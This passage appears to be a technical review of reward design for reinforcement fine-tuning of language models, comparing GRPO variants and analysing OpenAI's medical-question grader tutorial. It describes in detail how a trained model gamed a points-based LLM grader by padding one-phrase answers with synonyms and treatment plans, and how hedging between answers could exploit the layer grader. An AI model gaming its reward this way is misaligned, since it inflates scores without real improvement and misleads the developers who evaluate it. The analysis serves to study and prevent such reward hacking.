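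*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps GRPO's numerator, and divides it by a number that depends on how the terms correlate but not on their scale. Unlike DVAO, it keeps the extra weight that GRPO gives to groups with conflicting terms. Its average score on four programming tests was higher than GRPO's and GDPO's at every model size, by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO. DVAO and CorrGRPO treat conflict in opposite ways and both report gains, so the gains are weak evidence about which theory is right.

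A third approach corrects for terms that measure nearly the same thing. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that adding separately normalized terms counts whatever they share once per term. Gates make this worse because all the gated terms drop to zero together. Their method removes the correlation between terms before adding them. With three terms on a tool-calling task, it earned 3.8 percent more training reward than GDPO in seven paired runs, but its accuracy on new prompts was no better (43.8 against 44.6 out of 100). With four terms, its accuracy was about 3 points lower than GDPO's.

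The correction can also turn a term against itself. For two terms with weights a and b, it trains the policy to lower the one with less weight if their correlation is above

2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen on mathematics problems, where they rewarded format only if the answer was correct. The format and correctness terms had a correlation of about 0.98 early on, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. They advise developers to merge such near-duplicate terms, and they don't recommend their own method for improving accuracy on new prompts.

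Liang and colleagues argue that GDPO still implicitly weights the terms, because conflicting terms compete in the same update. Their method, PRISM, trains one version of the policy for each term and another to model failure on any term. The versions share one model and differ in a learned prefix. For each token, PRISM adds up the scores from the per-term versions and subtracts those from the failure version. Developers can change the balance between terms after training, but memory and computation grow with the number of terms.

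On GPQA, the share of answers both correct and in the right format was as follows:

| Model | GRPO, sum | GRPO, product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 6.3% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.2% | 11.2% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5% | 24.1% | 26.8% | 28.6% |

Most of the large gain on the first model came from format, since accuracy stayed between 28 and 33 percent for every method, and random guessing among four options would get 25 percent. The paper also reports an 8-point overall lead for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of its averages doesn't match the figures beside it. Computing that average the same way as the others reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

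These papers also provide independent tests of GDPO against GRPO on the same sum of terms. The table gives accuracy out of 100.

| Experiment | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPO*, tool calling, 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues, tool calling, 7B | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics, 8B | 46.3 | 14.7 |
| Liang and colleagues, tool calling, 3B | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Hu and colleagues, programming, average of four sizes | 38.0 | 38.4 |
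| Olaleye and colleagues, tool calling, two terms | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, tool calling, three terms | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, tool calling, four terms | 51.9 | 51.6 |

Outside Nvidia's own paper, GDPO usually gains less than 2 points, if anything. The only larger gain came in the run with three terms, where GRPO's results varied a lot from seed to seed. These figures may understate GDPO's benefit, because authors promoting a rival method have little reason to tune it carefully. But a developer who can't change the training loop probably loses little by not using GDPO, and can still write a gate.

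## A full case: training a model to give one-phrase clinical answers

OpenAI's tutorial *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training o4-mini on the same medical questions with three graders in turn. The reward didn't rise with the first grader, and it rose with the second because the model padded its answers. The third produced a modest gain, but it's unclear whether that gain is real.

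Each question describes a patient and asks for something like the diagnosis or the next treatment. The prompt told the model to answer with exactly one phrase, in lowercase, without explanations. OpenAI picked 100 questions for training and 100 for testing from 9,169 questions that open with the patient's age.

The questions come from multiple-choice exams, although OpenAI describes them as real-world transcripts. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, had GPT-4o rewrite exam items as open questions with one correct answer. Many reference answers still read like answer options. One about burns begins "heterograft application with sutures to secure it in place" and later mentions daily washes. A doctor could know the right treatment but word it differently.

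### The string grader

The first grader compared spelling:

score = 0.85 × `token_set_ratio` + 0.15 × exact match

Here are five of the untrained model's answers to the training questions:

| Reference | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| double-stranded, enveloped dna virus | enveloped double stranded linear dna virus | 0.85 |
| gall stone ileus | gallstone ileus | 0.82 |
| pituitary adenoma | hypopituitarism | 0.48 |
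| postinfectious glomerulonephritis | acute rheumatic fever | 0.22 |
| hippocampus | amygdala | 0.18 |

"Gallstone ileus" is correct but loses 0.18 because of a space. "Hypopituitarism" is a shortage of pituitary hormones, which a pituitary adenoma (a tumor of the gland) can cause, but it earns 0.48 only because it shares letters with "pituitary adenoma".

The untrained model's average score was 0.57, 0.59 and 0.57 in three runs. OpenAI calls this average "accuracy" and treats it as a strong sign that training can help, but the average includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of correct answers. In the first run, 16 of the 100 answers got full marks, and the other 84 averaged 0.49.

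This grader rewards padding. A padded answer that contains the whole reference gets full marks from RapidFuzz's `token_set_ratio`, so it scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85, more than "gallstone ileus" gets. Even part of the reference helps, and adding "pituitary" to "hypopituitarism" raises its score from 0.48 to 0.59.

Padding an exact match lowers its score by 0.15, but only 16 percent of the answers were exact matches. For the rest, padding that completes the reference would raise the score by 0.36 on average. If the score stays the same when padding doesn't complete the reference, padding every answer raises the average score as long as it completes the reference for more than about 8 percent of the inexact answers.

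Yet the reward stayed flat in training. OpenAI attributes this to a signal that wasn't rich enough. I doubt that, because the scores varied a lot. Much of the variation came from wording the model couldn't predict, such as whether the reference answer spelled "gallstone" as one word or two. OpenAI's stronger model o3 averaged only 0.60 on the same questions, so knowing more medicine apparently didn't help much.

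OpenAI advises customers to check that experts working independently would agree on the answers. Here, the experts might well agree on the disease but word it differently.

Chen and colleagues got good results from a much coarser reward on questions from the same collection. GPT-4o judged each answer, and the policy earned 1 if it was right and 0.1 if it was wrong. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on medical benchmarks from 59.8 to 63.9. When they checked 200 verdicts by hand, GPT-4o was right about 95 percent of the time, while searching the response for the reference string was right 70.5 to 74.5 percent of the time. They trained on about 200 times as many questions as OpenAI, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the reward's accuracy mattered more than its smoothness.

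### The points grader

For the second grader, OpenAI had GPT-4.1 award points from a list and add them up, with the total kept between 0 and 1. The table applies a plain reading of the list to three answers when the reference is "aspirin". (Acetylsalicylic acid is another name for aspirin, and clopidogrel is a different drug that also prevents clots.)

| Line in the rubric | Points | "acetylsalicylic acid" | "clopidogrel" | "aspirin plus nitroglycerin" |
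|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | +0.15 | | | |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 | 0.35 | | 0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Partial overlap of terms | +0.15 | | | 0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 | | | |
| Total | | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The padded answer scores higher than the correct synonym and may even score higher than the reference, "aspirin". A judge that applies all four positive lines to "aspirin" gives it 1.00, but one that requires a synonym to be a different word gives it 0.65.

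Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, as the model padded its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was "continue unfractionated heparin", the model also recommended starting warfarin and specified how long to overlap the two drugs. When it was "aspirin", the model gave a dose and added nitroglycerin. OpenAI reports that clinical accuracy didn't improve, which makes this gaming, but it published no expert grades for these answers.

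The rubric doesn't penalize extra text. Its only deduction is for completely unrelated answers, and this has no effect because the total can't go below zero. The judge's input also contained only the reference and the answer, so it didn't include the requirement to answer in one phrase.

OpenAI blames word overlap, but that line adds only 0.15. For a single answer's score to rise by 0.20 or more, it must also gain from one of the 0.35 lines, unless the judge counted a phrase inside a longer answer as an exact match. Lowering the reward for overlap would therefore have left most of the incentive in place.

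Before training, OpenAI used o3 to test whether this grader ranked better answers higher. But the answers in that test came from the untrained model, and the ones printed in the tutorial are all short, so the test probably contained few padded answers, if any.

The same thing happens with much longer rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions that each had their own list of criteria. They separate two causes of gaming: a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves out a fault.

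A more accurate judge helped with the first problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly earned medical credit that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

A better judge didn't fix the omissions. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for stating something, and the trained model wrote longer answers that made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found that factual correctness and conciseness declined.

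OpenAI's points grader looks like a case of omission. GPT-4.1 could have applied the rubric perfectly and still rewarded the padding.

### The layer grader

OpenAI's third grader, again GPT-4.1, first sorts the answer into one of six layers:

| Relation to the reference | Clinical similarity |
|---|---|
| Same concept or an accepted synonym | 1.00 |
| Same concept, harmless modifier differs | 0.85 |
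| Same family, wrong subtype | 0.45 |
| Same organ system, different disease or treatment | 0.30 |
| Partly similar mechanism | 0.10 |
| Unrelated | 0 |

For every layer but the last, which scores 0, the judge then computes

score = 0.90 × clinical similarity + 0.10 × spelling similarity

and takes off 0.05 if the answer leaves out an important word from the reference, such as "acute" or "left".

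The prompt includes seven worked examples. "Valproic acid" for "valproate" scores 0.982 because the two are practically the same drug, while "beta-thalassemia minor" for "beta-thalassemia major" scores 0.488 because the minor form is mostly harmless and the major form isn't. The string grader would have scored the second pair about as high as a correct answer with a typo.

Some of the prompt's examples don't follow its scoring rules. "Pancreatitis" for "acute pancreatitis" should lose 0.05 for the missing "acute" and score 0.793, but the prompt gives it 0.843. The prompt also lists the spelling similarity of "valproate" and "valproic acid" as 0.82, but the normalized Levenshtein similarity it specifies is 0.54. Spelling similarity has a weight of 0.10, so that error changes the score by only 0.03.

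OpenAI says the new prompt has stricter output constraints. In the printed version, these constraints apply to the format of the judge's own reply. The printed prompt doesn't limit the length of the answer being graded and has no rule for answers that name several things.

Padding does lower the score, because extra text reduces the spelling similarity. The trained model answered one question with "acute rheumatic fever", which was the entire reference answer, followed by 78 more characters about its cause and mechanism. If the judge puts this response in the top layer, it scores 0.92 instead of 1.00.

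That discourages padding when one answer is clearly the most likely, but not necessarily when the choice is uncertain. Suppose two drugs in the same family are equally likely to be correct. A single guess scores 1.00 if right and about 0.43 if wrong, or 0.71 on average. Naming both scores about 0.95 in the top layer, 0.82 in the next and 0.46 in the one below that. Naming both therefore scores better than guessing if GPT-4.1 places the answer in either of the top two layers, and the prompt leaves that judgment to GPT-4.1.

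A word count in code would have been a more direct fix. Used as a gate, it could give 0 to answers more than a few words longer than the reference. (A fixed limit wouldn't work, since the burns reference has 15 words.)

### Whether the answers improved

OpenAI used the layer grader to score three runs of each model on the test questions:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Reasoning tokens per answer |
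|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, untrained | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 | 424 |
| o3, untrained | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 | 353 |
| o4-mini, trained | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 1,820 |

The trained model beat its untrained version in every run, by 5 points on average. But the layer grader also supplied the training reward, so gaming it would raise these scores too. The test is also small, with only 100 questions, and two runs of o3 on it differed by more than 6 points.

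OpenAI's chart of the score distribution, offered as further evidence of stronger medical reasoning, seems to show scores from the string grader by mistake. The example answers printed just before it include "carotid duplex ultrasound" for "carotid doppler", with a score of 0.5525. The string grader gives exactly that score (0.85 × 0.65), but the layer grader couldn't, because it rounds to three decimals.

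Read that way, the chart shows that the trained model did worse. It matched the reference exactly 20 times to the untrained model's 24, and its average was roughly 0.03 lower. In the same run, the layer grader had scored the trained model 0.05 higher than the untrained one.

The string grader measures medical accuracy poorly, so this doesn't show that the answers got worse. It takes 0.15 off a correct answer for any extra word, and OpenAI acknowledges that some wordiness remained. I suspect the model got somewhat better at the medicine and somewhat worse at answering in one phrase. It used four times as many reasoning tokens as before, which may well have helped with the harder cases.

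Doctors could settle this by marking the answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI used o3 for its spot checks and says expert review is essential. Experts would also need to check the reference answers, because o3 and the trained model both scored zero on some of the same questions, which may mean those reference answers were wrong.

### Why padding appeared only under the points grader

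The string grader also rewarded padding, but the model didn't learn to pad. Both padded answers that OpenAI quotes contain the whole reference answer, so the string grader would have given them 0.85, well above its average of 0.57. OpenAI doesn't discuss this. It published no answers from the first training run, but the reward would probably have risen if padding had spread.

One possible reason is that the policy found the shortcut more easily under the points grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases, such as a bonus for self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against it. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers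 early in training.

Under the points grader, an answer with the right idea and some extra detail scored well however the model worded it, so longer answers probably tended to be good ones from the start. Under the string grader, extra detail raised the score only if it happened to use the reference's words, and the top-scoring answer was always a bare phrase. A policy just beginning to add words would have been rewarded for it much less consistently.

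The first run may also have been too short for the model to learn the same padding from the string grader. OpenAI gives settings only for the final run, which made five passes over the 100 questions.

A new run could test both explanations by recording the length of every answer and continuing long after the reward levels off. It would need different models, because OpenAI has retired o4-mini and plans to shut down GPT-4.1, the judge, on January 14, 2027.
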